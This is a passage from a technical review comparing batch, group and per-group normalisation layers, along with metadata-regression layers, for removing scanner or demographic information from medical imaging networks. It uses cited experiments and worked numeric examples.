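|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SRI | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ADNI | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Every batch thus contained 80 scans with the same mix of studies and diagnoses. The batch mean still varied with the individuals drawn, but the network could not have learned anything about a scan's origin from changes in that mix. The dcor² of 0.30 with BN must therefore come from features of the scans themselves. The dcor² of 0.34 with GN supports this, since GN cannot use the batch.

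Even with the fixed batches, recognising which study a scan came from could still help the network classify it. A network that recognised an ADNI scan could rule out HIV, and one that recognised an SRI scan could rule out cognitive impairment. Neither shortcut helps with patients from UCSF, where all four categories were equally common in each batch. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy only on those patients.

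Accuracy was similar with the two layers, averaging 45.6% with BN and 46.1% with GN over the four diagnostic categories, compared with 25% for random guessing. GN correctly classified more of the healthy people (14.1% against 9.6%) and more of those with HIV only (66.9% against 62.2%), while BN did better on both categories with cognitive impairment. UCSF had only 37 patients with HIV alone, so the difference in that category is fewer than two people. Neither these results nor the dcor² values have confidence intervals, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference between 0.30 and 0.34 is more than chance.

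It is also unclear whether the baseline used BN. The table of results lists the baseline separately from BN, with a dcor² of 0.26 and an accuracy of 37.8%, but the text says that it had BN in all four convolutional stages and that the researchers then replaced those BN layers with their own correction. Elsewhere, the paper describes BN and GN in general terms as additions to a plain network, which fits the table better. If the baseline had no normalisation, both layers increased the dependence on the study. Otherwise, the experiment had no network without normalisation and can only compare BN with GN.

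The results of Vento and colleagues on scans from the same three studies, described in the previous section, suggest the opposite. At every batch size, their network depended less on which study a scan came from when it used BN than when it used no normalisation.

The BN network may have depended less on the study partly because its outputs contained less information of any kind, since its accuracy was lower at three of the four batch sizes. This cannot fully explain the difference, because with batches of 160 the two networks were almost equally accurate, yet the BN network still depended much less on the study.

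The two experiments normalised different layers and measured dependence at different points. Lu and colleagues used the features from the convolutional layers, while Vento and colleagues used the final outputs, which can discard information that earlier features still contain. The earlier study also had 335 UCSF patients with only cognitive impairment, while the later one had 148. The choice of layer may matter as much as the choice between BN and no normalisation, but neither experiment varied the layer on its own for BN.

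### Actions and scenes in video

The video experiment tested whether a network recognises what people are doing or merely where they are. A swimming pool in the background, for instance, makes swimming a good guess. Lu and colleagues trained on 481,000 clips and used the 50 most common scenes as metadata. Their network with BN had a dcor² of 0.335 with the scene, against 0.307 for the same network with its BN layers removed. The network with BN was also worse at recognising actions, with a mean average precision (a score that combines missed actions and false alarms) of 39.7% against 42.4%.

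The small difference in dcor² may depend on when training stopped. During training, the value rose in the network without BN and fell in the one with BN, so longer training might have closed the gap. The paper gives a single result for each version, without a confidence interval. Unlike a scanner or skin shade, a scene is often real evidence about the action, so a good network may use it.

### Scanner artefacts

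GN has a clearer advantage when a scanner produces images unlike those in the training set. In *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*, Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean knee MRI scans to detect ligament injuries, meniscus tears and cartilage damage. They then tested the networks on scans with simulated artefacts, which are distortions caused by the equipment or the patient's movement.

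Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the injury a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The gains of GN and layer normalisation over BN were as follows:

| Simulated artefact | Typical cause | Gain over BN in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wave-like stripes ("spikes") | electrical discharge in the receiver | 10 to 15 points at high intensities |
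| Rician noise | change in the scanner's field strength | 10 to 15 points at high intensities |
| Uneven brightness | non-uniform magnetic or radio fields | 8 points |
| Ghosting (repeated outlines) | involuntary movement, such as a heartbeat | 4 points |
| Rigid motion | shifts and rotations of the body part | about none |

BN is vulnerable because it relies on running statistics. Suppose it has stored a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 for both channels in the earlier example. It turns the clean values 3, 9, 11 and 17 into −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If a scanner doubles the values and adds 5, BN outputs 0.2, 2.6, 3.4 and 5.8. All four are positive, so a ReLU that used to block half of them lets them all through, and the later layers receive values far outside their usual range. GN calculates a new mean and standard deviation for the image, so it still outputs −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.

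Measurements by Madaan and colleagues fit this explanation. BN's performance fell more the further the test images' statistics were from those it had stored. Spikes and Rician noise changed the variance most, and GN had its largest advantage on these two artefacts. Recalculating BN's statistics on the test images helped with both but less with the others, and it could make the results worse when artefacts were severe. Recalculation also requires a set of scans from the new conditions, whereas GN needs only the scan it is processing.

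The BN networks lost accuracy under every artefact when trained with batches of 8 to 128, so changing the batch size did not solve the problem. For some artefacts, a network without normalisation did better than one with BN, which again suggests that the stored statistics are the weakness. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because the researchers searched over four learning rates and five settings of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each method.

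The experiment included no demographic groups, but its results could apply to groups of patients. If one hospital's scanner often produces such artefacts, a network with BN will make more mistakes about that hospital's patients, and GN could narrow the gap. Even if GN made the network equally accurate across hospitals, its features could still reveal which hospital each scan came from.

Real scanners differ in more ways than these simulations cover. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested networks on MRI, CT and X-ray images from a different manufacturer's equipment, and performance fell in 11 of 14 settings. The problem that Madaan and colleagues simulated is common in practice, but their results do not measure how much of a real loss GN would prevent.

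In *Understanding and Improving Group Normalization*, Gunawan, Yin and Zhang (2022) concluded from image classification experiments that GN is more sensitive than BN to distortion, both from external noise and from disturbances that training methods add to prevent overfitting. GN's robustness on knee scans may therefore depend on the kind of image and distortion, and a hospital would need to test both layers on its own equipment.

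### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of BN and GN by demographic group are hard to find. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues includes six datasets that would suit such a comparison because they have labels for gender, race, age or skin type. One has about 17,000 skin images, 48% of lighter skin and 52% of darker skin. It is far larger than the face collection used in 2021. But among training choices, Tan and colleagues highlight the optimiser, learning rate, pretrained weights, network depth, batch size and weight decay, not the type of normalisation layer.

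In the benchmark, the optimiser and learning rate clearly affected differences between groups, which suggests that researchers should tune both separately for BN and GN to compare the two fairly. With a shared learning rate, one layer could appear fairer only because that rate suited it.

Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation, which normalises each sample separately, so they provide indirect evidence about that approach. In a 2025 experiment, Shah and colleagues trained one on brain scans to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and healthy ageing. The average dcor² between its features and the participants' age and sex was 0.25 for people with Alzheimer's and 0.20 for each of the other two categories.

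The estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the Alzheimer's category. Small samples tend to inflate dcor², but sample size alone probably does not explain the higher figures, because the same kind of network had values of only 0.05 to 0.09 after a correction that uses the metadata. In a second test, on 10,015 images of skin lesions, the dcor² between a vision transformer's features and the patient's age was 0.09. These results suggest that information about age and sex can remain in a network that normalises every person separately. Neither test included a version with BN or GN, so we cannot tell which of the two would have retained less of this information.

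## Does it help to compute the statistics separately for each group?

Neither batch normalisation (BN) nor group normalisation (GN) uses the group label, so neither can subtract one number from the scans of hospital A and another from those of hospital B. A layer that receives the label can do so. For a sample from group $g$, it computes

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu_g}{\sigma_g},$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of that group's samples in the batch. In the channel from the earlier examples, with group means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the results are:

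| Sample | Original value | BN, evenly mixed batch | Per-group standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of A | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Average member of B | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Member of A with the value 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member of B with the value 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Computing the statistics separately for each group makes both group averages 0 and the spreads equal, even if the spreads were 1 and 3 before. If both groups follow bell curves, this channel no longer carries information about group membership, and the accuracy of the best possible guess falls from 84% to 50%.

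In the last two rows, two samples with the same value get different outputs because they belong to different groups. A hospital wants this if the offset comes from the scanner, but not if it reflects a real difference in health.

The layer also stores separate running statistics for each group, so the alignment continues at inference. If a network is instead trained on single-group batches but keeps one pooled set of running statistics, the alignment is lost at inference.

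### Separate scales and shifts for skin images

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, built such a layer for diagnosing skin diseases. Each group has its own statistics and its own learned scale and shift, while the groups share the convolutions:

$$y=\gamma_g\,\frac{x-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}+\beta_g .$$

The groups may not stay aligned, because each has its own shift. After this layer, the group means are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, so learned shifts of 0 and 2 would restore the original gap. Xu and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective. For each diagnosis, the penalty squares the difference between the share of group A and the share of group B that the network assigns to that diagnosis.

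They tested the method on two collections. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 images, about 30% of them of darker skin, and ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images, about 45% of them from women. The table gives accuracy and the equalised odds gap, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Data | Version | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | ordinary BN | 87.5% | 10.5 ± 1.0 |
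| Fitzpatrick-17k | per-group BN, no penalty | 87.2% | 9.9 ± 0.3 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | per-group BN and penalty | 84.7% | 7.7 ± 4.0 |
| ISIC 2019 | ordinary BN | 92.5% | 6.0 ± 1.7 |
| ISIC 2019 | per-group BN and penalty | 89.1% | 4.8 ± 2.7 |

Per-group BN alone narrowed the gap by 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs with ordinary BN. The full method narrowed it by 2.8 points on average, but its results varied too much across three runs to establish the size of the effect. The penalty without per-group BN widened the gaps. Combining the two with a tenth of the usual penalty weight made the network less fair than the original.

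The full method lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on both datasets. With two other network designs, accuracy on Fitzpatrick-17k fell by 4.6 and 6.9 points.

Xu and colleagues rank methods by the relative reduction in a fairness gap minus the relative loss of accuracy. Their best score, 48.8%, is for the gap between the groups' true negative rates. That gap fell by about half, from 1 percentage point to 0.5, while accuracy fell by 2.8 points, or 3% of its original value. A clinic might reject that trade-off despite its high score.

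A method with a similar name, fair identity normalisation, comes from eye-disease research. Luo, Tian and colleagues introduced it together with a glaucoma dataset for fairness research, and *FairDomain* (2024) cites their work.

### Penalising the gap that remains

Kose and Shen (2022), in *FairNorm*, separated the effect of per-group normalisation from that of additional penalties more clearly. They worked with graph neural networks, which classify people in a network partly from the features of those they are connected to. Their layer computes

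$$y=\gamma_g\,\frac{x-\alpha_g\mu_g}{\sigma_g}+\beta_g ,$$

where the network also learns $\alpha_g$, the portion of the group mean to subtract. With $\alpha_g=1$ it removes the whole mean, and with $\alpha_g=0$ none of it. The mean of group $g$ after the layer is

$$\bar\mu_g=\frac{\gamma_g(1-\alpha_g)\mu_g}{\sigma_g}+\beta_g ,$$

so the network has several ways to keep the groups apart. One penalty discourages this by adding the squared distance between the two groups' $\bar\mu_g$ to the training loss. A second penalises the largest deviations from each group's mean. Kose and Shen included it because they could prove that the gap after a ReLU is at most the gap before it plus the sizes of these deviations.

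They tested the method on two samples of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with region as the group and field of work as the label. A third dataset contained defendants released on bail in the United States. There the group was race, and the network predicted whether a defendant was likely to commit a violent crime. The table shows the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, with standard deviations over five random splits of the data:

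| Version | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 6.77 ± 1.8 | 1.66 ± 1.6 | 8.89 ± 0.7 |
| Per-group normalisation | 5.57 ± 1.3 | 2.48 ± 1.2 | 8.87 ± 1.2 |
| Per-group normalisation and penalties | 1.35 ± 1.2 | 1.26 ± 1.2 | 8.45 ± 1.0 |

Normalising each group separately narrowed the gap on one dataset, widened it on another and made no difference on the third. With the penalties, the gap on Pokec-z fell by four-fifths, and accuracy stayed at about 70.7%. Kose and Shen also combined a normalisation layer with other researchers' fairness penalties, and this reduced the same gap, in one case to 2.12. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from penalising differences between groups, not from the separate statistics.

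In the bail data, even the full method left almost the whole gap in place. The graph links defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, so a defendant's neighbours may still reveal race after the mean and spread of each feature are matched. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Mixing the statistics of two groups

GroupMixNorm, the layer by Pandey and colleagues, has no learned scale or shift that could separate the groups again. After standardising each group, it gives both groups a shared mean and standard deviation:

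$$\hat{z}=\big(\lambda\sigma_A+(1-\lambda)\sigma_B\big)\frac{z-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}+\lambda\mu_A+(1-\lambda)\mu_B .$$

The layer draws a new random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each batch. With group means of 0 and 2 and $\lambda=0.9$, an average member of either group becomes 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 in the next batch, an average member of either group becomes 1.9.

Pandey and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.1, so about four draws in five are below 0.1 or above 0.9. In most batches, one group therefore keeps nearly its original values while the other moves on top of it.

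At inference, the layer is switched off and passes every value on unchanged. The gap between A and B returns, so later layers again receive averages of 0 and 2. During training, these layers received features centred near 0 and near 2, and both groups appeared at both positions. The position therefore carried no information about the group or the label, so using it would not have improved the network's predictions. This probably explains why the layer can work without the group label at inference.

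The first test used the Adult dataset, which describes about 50,000 people from the 1994 US census. The network predicted whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year, and people were grouped by gender. With batches of 1,000 people, it achieved an average precision of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three measures of how its predictions differed between women and men were all below 0.03.

The second test was to recognise wavy hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. According to Pandey and colleagues, the network was about as fair as the best competing method on each fairness measure and kept a high average precision. Some competitors did well on one measure but not another.

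In a third test, they trained their network on the White and Black people in the Adult data, then added people of other races to the test set. The network remained fairer and more precise than the competitors. A layer with stored statistics for each group could process the added people only by assigning them to one of the known groups.

Pandey and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict income from the features and another to predict gender, then compared their weights. The similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 with GroupMixNorm and 0.205 without it, so the features used to predict income were less useful for predicting gender with GroupMixNorm. Gender could still have been easy to predict, because the similarity would be zero even if a classifier could identify everyone's gender from a separate set of features.

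The experiments compare GroupMixNorm with a plain classifier and other fairness methods, but not with per-group standardisation without mixing, so it is unclear how much the random $\lambda$ contributes.

### New statistics for new conditions

Replacing BN's stored statistics with ones computed from new data applies the same idea to images from a new scanner or of a different kind. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 4 on the training images, and poor contrast reduces it to 1 on the new images. Normalising the new images with the stored statistics gives values with a standard deviation of only 0.25, while normalising them with their own statistics gives a standard deviation of 1.

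Wu and Johnson tested this on an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. For each type of corruption, they computed new statistics from 1,000 corrupted images and measured the error on the rest, without changing any weights:

| Test images | Error with statistics from ordinary images | Error with statistics from the same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 52.5% |
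| JPEG compression | 40.4% | 36.7% |

When Wu and Johnson normalised clean images with the statistics from the contrast-corrupted images, the classifier's error on the clean images rose from 23.4% to 39.7%. In the example above, this is like dividing ordinary images by 1 instead of 4, which spreads their normalised values four times too widely. The new statistics are therefore better only for the group they were computed from, and using the wrong group's statistics can reduce accuracy by more than the correction improves it.

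Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, tested the same technique on 19 types of corruption. Using statistics from test batches of 128 images raised average accuracy from 41.6% to 53.1%, but accuracy on images with defocus blur fell from 38.0% to 37.2%.

### Batches that contain several shifts

These results come from test batches that each contained one type of corruption. A hospital network may receive images from several scanners at once, and then the batch statistics describe a mixture. *Adapt in the Wild* found that batch statistics worked poorly in this situation.

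Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, looked for the groups automatically. At each BN layer, their method computes the mean of every channel for each image and links the image to the one with the most similar set of means. Images connected by such links form a cluster, for which the method computes a separate mean and variance. It then blends them with the training statistics:

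$$\mu=0.8\,\mu_{\text{train}}+0.2\,\mu_{\text{cluster}},\qquad \sigma^2=0.8\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+0.2\,\sigma^2_{\text{cluster}} .$$

They tested it on corrupted versions of ImageNet and of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each batch of 64 images contained a mix of 15 corruptions. The table shows accuracy:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
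| Training | 57.39% | 28.59% | 25.64% |
| Whole test batch | 61.96% | 32.12% | 18.72% |
| Whole test batch, blended with training | 62.41% | 33.22% | 21.92% |
| Clusters, blended with training | 71.54% | 39.75% | 29.21% |

On ImageNet, statistics from the whole mixed batch performed worse than no adaptation, while blended cluster statistics performed better than both. Dividing the batch into clusters evidently helped, even without labels for the corruptions.

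The blend makes only a small correction. If the training mean is 0 and a cluster's mean is 2, the blended mean is 0.4, and subtracting it leaves the cluster's mean at 1.6 before scaling. Jiang and colleagues keep so much of the training statistics because a small cluster may contain only a few classes. Its mean then partly reflects those classes, and subtracting all of it would remove useful information.

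This approach could help when nobody has recorded which scanner produced each image. It is less certain to help with demographic groups, because images may cluster by lighting, pose or diagnosis instead of by sex or skin tone.

### Using the same scheme in training and at inference

A hospital might consider taking a network trained with ordinary BN and simply storing separate statistics for women and men. Wu and Johnson found how badly this can go with the RetinaNet object detector, whose five image scales play the role of groups here:

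| Statistics in training | Statistics at inference | Learned scale and shift | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooled | pooled | shared | 39.1 |
| pooled | separate | shared | 2.1 |
| separate | pooled | shared | 34.1 |
| separate | separate | shared | 39.1 |
| separate | pooled | separate | 35.5 |
| separate | separate | separate | 39.2 |

The detector worked equally well with pooled or separate statistics, as long as training and inference used the same kind. Switching from pooled to separate statistics after training made it nearly useless. Giving each group its own scale and shift made little difference, and did not fix a mismatch between training and inference.

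In the channel with groups A and B, the later layers of a network trained on pooled statistics adapt to group averages of −0.71 and 0.71. If an engineer then switches to separate statistics, both averages become 0 and the later layers receive features they were not trained on. Switching from separate to pooled statistics brings back the gap between the averages, as happens after training on single-group batches.

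Re-estimating statistics for corrupted photographs also happens after training, yet it reduced the error. That network was trained only on ordinary photographs, and the new statistics moved the corrupted images back towards the range of its training data. RetinaNet was trained on all five scales, so the new statistics moved features out of their usual range. A hospital can therefore reasonably try new statistics for a new scanner, but for groups that were mixed in training, it should retrain the network.

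The five scales may differ from each other much more than women's scans differ from men's, so the size of the drop in RetinaNet can't be used to predict the effect for demographic groups. On the same task, the detector scored 39.5 with GN, which avoids the choice, and 38.7 without any normalisation in these layers.

### Differences that survive the alignment

Two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation in every channel and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two channels both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, but their correlation is 0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B. The two values usually have the same sign in A and opposite signs in B. If they are jointly normal, guessing A when the signs agree and B when they differ is right about 80% of the time.

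Per-group standardisation leaves the correlations between channels unchanged, because it handles each channel separately. Whitening each group with its own covariance matrix would remove the difference in correlations between groups, but it requires many more estimates. With 64 channels, standardisation uses 64 means and 64 variances per group, and whitening needs another 2,016 covariances.

Even a single channel can reveal the group through the shape of its distribution. Suppose half of group A's values are −1 and half are 1, while 90% of group B's values are −1/3 and 10% are 3. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but they have no values in common, so any single value identifies its group.

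Mehrbod and colleagues propose a method that addresses differences in shape. It divides the test values in each channel into 100 intervals at their percentiles, then stretches or compresses each interval to match the corresponding one in the training data. For example, the lowest tenth of the test values moves to where the lowest tenth of the training values was. Average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images was originally 41.6%, and rose to 53.1% after matching only the mean and variance and to 54.4% with this method. Most of the gain therefore came from the mean and variance, at least for this kind of shift. The method treats channels one at a time, so it would not remove the difference in correlation.

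### When one group is ill more often

A difference between group means may come from the disease itself. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, and a feature is 1 for everyone who is ill and 0 for everyone who is well. This is a perfect diagnostic feature that treats both groups alike. But the group means are 0.6 and 0.2, and centring each group produces:

| | Before centring | Group A after centring | Group B after centring |
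|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Well | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Two identical ill patients from different groups now have different values, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each value by its group's standard deviation widens the difference, giving 0.82 and 2.

In this ideal case, a threshold of 0.1 would still separate the ill from the well. With a more realistic feature, the mismatch causes errors. Suppose random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to everyone's value. Before centring, a threshold of 0.5 detects 84% of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags 16% of healthy people. After centring, the results with a threshold of 0.1 are:

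| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected | 73% | 92% |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 8% | 27% |

The correction has created a 19-percentage-point gap in detection where there was none, and the group with more illness has more missed cases.

Separate learned shifts, as in FairAdaBN, could undo the damage by adding 0.6 to group A and 0.2 to group B, but this would also undo the alignment. FairAdaBN's penalty discourages this because it is lowest when both groups receive each diagnosis at the same rate. With illness rates of 60% and 20%, even a network that diagnosed everyone correctly would have a penalty of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This may be one reason the method lost accuracy, although the experiments do not show how much the disease rates differed between the groups.

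Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) point out in *FairREAD* that some diseases vary in frequency or appearance with age and sex, so removing all demographic information can make a diagnosis less accurate. Their chest X-ray classifier first removes this information from the image features, then rescales the features using the patient's recorded attributes. This is meant to keep what is medically relevant about age or sex while discarding misleading associations in the image.

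Another option is to estimate the offset between groups while holding the diagnosis constant, for example by including the diagnosis in a regression. In this example, ill patients have the same average in both groups, as do healthy people, so the estimated offset would be zero and the feature would not change.

### Small groups

Splitting a batch by group leaves fewer samples for each mean and variance. If 10% of patients belong to group B, a batch of 32 contains about three patients from that group. With a standard deviation of 1 within the group, the mean of three samples has a standard error of 0.58. This noise is more than a quarter of the gap of 2 that the correction should remove.

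In about 16% of such batches, B has one member or none. A single member's value equals the group mean, so in a fully connected layer, normalisation sets every channel to 0 and removes all information about that patient. In a convolutional layer, the variance can still be computed across positions in the image, and the calculation becomes instance normalisation.

One remedy is to combine the group's statistics with more stable ones. Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, derives the best weight for combining the training mean with the mean of a test batch. Ignoring a correction for skewed distributions, the weight on the training mean is

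$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_Q^2/m}{\Delta^2+\sigma_P^2/n+\sigma_Q^2/m} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between the means, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the training and test variances, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of training and test samples. The same reasoning applies to a small group and a large pool of other samples. If both variances are 1, $n$ is very large and the small group has eight samples, the weight on the pool is 3% when the means differ by 2 and 33% when they differ by 0.5. With two samples and a difference of 0.5, it rises to 67%.

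When the groups are similar and one of them is small, most of the weight should therefore go to the larger pool. However, Kimura's formula minimises the error in the mean, not the number of wrong diagnoses. It would give a low training weight for a large shift, whereas Jiang and colleagues used 80% throughout.

Separate parameters create a similar problem at the level of the whole dataset. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each group its own classifier and warn that it can overfit if the group has little data. They therefore adopt a group's classifier only if, on a separate validation set, it is at least as accurate for that group as a model trained on everyone. A hospital could apply the same check to per-group BN if it has enough patients from the small group to measure the difference.

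### The group label at inference

The methods differ in when they need to know a person's group:

| Method | Group label in training | Group label at inference |
|---|---|---|
| FairAdaBN | yes | yes |
| FairNorm | yes | yes |
| GroupMixNorm | yes | no |
| New statistics for a new condition | no | the condition must be known |
| Statistics for automatic clusters | no | no |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it needs the label at inference. The label may be missing or wrong, and some people may not fit any of the available categories. In the channel with means of 0 and 2, if the hospital has recorded an average member of B as a member of A, that person gets the value 2 instead of 0.

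Using the label can also be unlawful. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues point to a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US employment discrimination law. It prohibits setting different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. They note that European Union law leaves more room for such corrections.

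Standardising each group separately can have the same effect as setting a different cut-off for each group. Suppose an employer standardises test scores separately for groups A and B, which have means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, and accepts everyone above 0.5. Members of A then need an original score above 0.5, and members of B need one above 2.5. In a deep network, the effect on the final decision is harder to trace, but the layer still applies a different formula to each group. The employment rule does not directly govern medical diagnosis, where doctors routinely take age and sex into account.

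Removing the label at inference may not settle the legal question, because a network may infer the group from the input. Lohaus and colleagues trained face classifiers with a penalty on differences between the groups' average predictions, much like the one in FairAdaBN. They tested 72 combinations of a target, such as smiling, and a protected attribute, such as gender. In 71 of them, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover from the network's last layer, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case, a linear classifier could identify gender with 98% accuracy. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the groups in order to treat them differently, and the researchers argue that this too is disparate treatment.

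They did not test normalisation layers, and they do not expect the same result from methods that try to remove group information from the features. GroupMixNorm is such a method, since its later layers receive aligned groups during training. But the original gap between groups returns at inference, so an employer relying on the method would need to check whether the trained network still responds to that gap.

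## Can the group's effect be regressed out of the features?

Separate statistics suit a variable with a few categories, such as two sexes or three hospitals, but not age, which has too many values. They also don't suit several variables at once, because a batch may contain nobody with a given age, sex and hospital. Medical statisticians usually handle such variables by regression, estimating how much a measurement changes with each variable and subtracting that amount. Metadata normalisation (MDN), a layer introduced by Lu and colleagues in 2021, does this to the features inside a network during training. It adjusts features rather than pixels because a linear model cannot describe how age or a scanner changes an image pixel by pixel.

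### From a linear model to a residual

Let $f$ hold the values of one feature for all $N$ training samples. The table $X$ has one row per sample and one column per metadata variable, plus a column of ones for the intercept. The model is

$$f=X\beta+r ,$$

where $X\beta$ is the part of the feature that the metadata explain and the residual $r$ is the rest. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. At that point the derivative, $-2X^\top(f-X\beta)$, is zero, which gives

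$$\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top f,\qquad r=f-X\beta .$$

MDN passes only $r$ to the next layer. Because $X^\top r=0$, the residual has no ordinary correlation with any of the metadata variables.

With a single binary variable, $g=0$ for group A and $g=1$ for group B, the model predicts $\beta_0$ for everyone in A and $\beta_0+\beta_1$ for everyone in B. The prediction with the smallest squared error for a set of numbers is their mean, so $\beta_0$ is the mean of A, $\beta_0+\beta_1$ is the mean of B, and

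$$r_i=f_i-\bar f_{g_i} .$$

MDN subtracts each group's mean. If the feature values are 3 and 9 at one hospital and 11 and 17 at another, the means are 6 and 14, and MDN outputs −3, 3, −3 and 3. Without the intercept, the only coefficient would be 14, which MDN would subtract from the second hospital's values. The second hospital's mean would become 0, while the first's would stay at 6.

MDN does not divide by each group's standard deviation, so differences in spread remain. If groups A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 3, guessing B whenever a residual is more than 1.57 from zero, and A otherwise, is right 74% of the time.

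Equal means still give a useful guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if the group means are equal. However, later layers with a ReLU are not linear and could use the difference in spread to predict the group.

For a continuous variable such as age, the regression removes only a straight-line trend. In the earlier example, the feature equals the square of a variable with the values −1, 0 and 1. The slope is zero, so MDN subtracts only the mean, and the squared distance correlation (dcor²) stays at 0.32. Adding a column with the squared variable would remove this relation, but the researcher would have to know to add it.

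### Why the label belongs in the regression

If illness is more common in one group, part of the gap between the group means comes from the illness. Lu and colleagues therefore add the label $y$ to the model but subtract only the metadata part:

$$f=X\beta_X+y\beta_y+r,\qquad \text{output}=f-X\beta_X .$$

Suppose that B's scanner adds $a$ to a feature, that illness adds $c$, and that shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the groups are ill. A regression without the label estimates the gap between the groups as

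$$a+c\,(p_B-p_A),$$

while a regression with the label estimates it as $a$. In the earlier example, with illness rates of 60% in A and 20% in B, $a=0$ and $c=1$. With the label, the regression fits the feature perfectly with a group coefficient of zero, so MDN leaves every value unchanged. Without it, the estimated gap is −0.4, and the layer would give equally ill patients from the two groups different values.

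Leaving out the label can also hide a real scanner effect. If B's scanner adds 0.5 in the same example, the regression without the label estimates a gap of only 0.1 and leaves most of the scanner effect in the features.

The effects of group and label can be separated only if the two are not perfectly correlated. If everyone in B were ill and everyone in A well, $X^\top X$, with the label column included, would have no inverse. A strong correlation makes the estimate less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the group coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if group and label were uncorrelated.

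*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested regression without the label on 19,237 chest X-rays. The diagnosis was a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Regressing the tube out of the features of three pretrained networks made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. A small neural network that was given the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC between 0.066 and 0.142 higher than before the regression. This can happen because the subtraction creates a new gap between patients with the same diagnosis, as in the example with unequal illness rates.

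### The estimate from a batch

During training, a network processes only one batch at a time, and the features change after every update. Lu and colleagues rewrite the solution as an average over samples and replace the average over all $N$ samples with one over the $M$ samples in the batch. Leaving the label aside again, this gives

$$\hat\beta=N(X^\top X)^{-1}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}x_if_i .$$

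The matrix $X^\top X$ depends only on the metadata, so they compute its inverse once, on the whole training set.

This shortcut introduces an error of its own. For two equally common groups, the formula divides the sum of each group's values by the expected number of members, $M/2$, rather than the actual number. For example, a batch of eight might contain six samples from A, all equal to 10, and two from B, both equal to 12. The estimated means are then 60/4 = 15 and 24/4 = 6. Subtracting them changes A's values to −5 and B's to 6, which widens the gap from 2 to 11.

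The error is smaller for features centred near zero. In the channel with group means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the estimated gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8/M}$, which is 1 for a batch of eight, 0.5 for 32 and 0.2 for 200.

MDN is therefore itself a batch-level method. It addresses the group information in a sample, but it also makes each sample's output depend on the rest of the batch, and small batches make the correction unreliable.

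At inference, MDN uses stored coefficients, which it updates at every training step much like running statistics:

$$\beta_{\text{run}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\beta_{\text{run}}+\eta\,\hat\beta .$$

The output for a new sample is $f-x^\top\beta_{\text{run}}$, which leaves out the coefficient for the label. The network therefore needs the new patient's metadata but not the diagnosis it is meant to predict.

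### What MDN achieved

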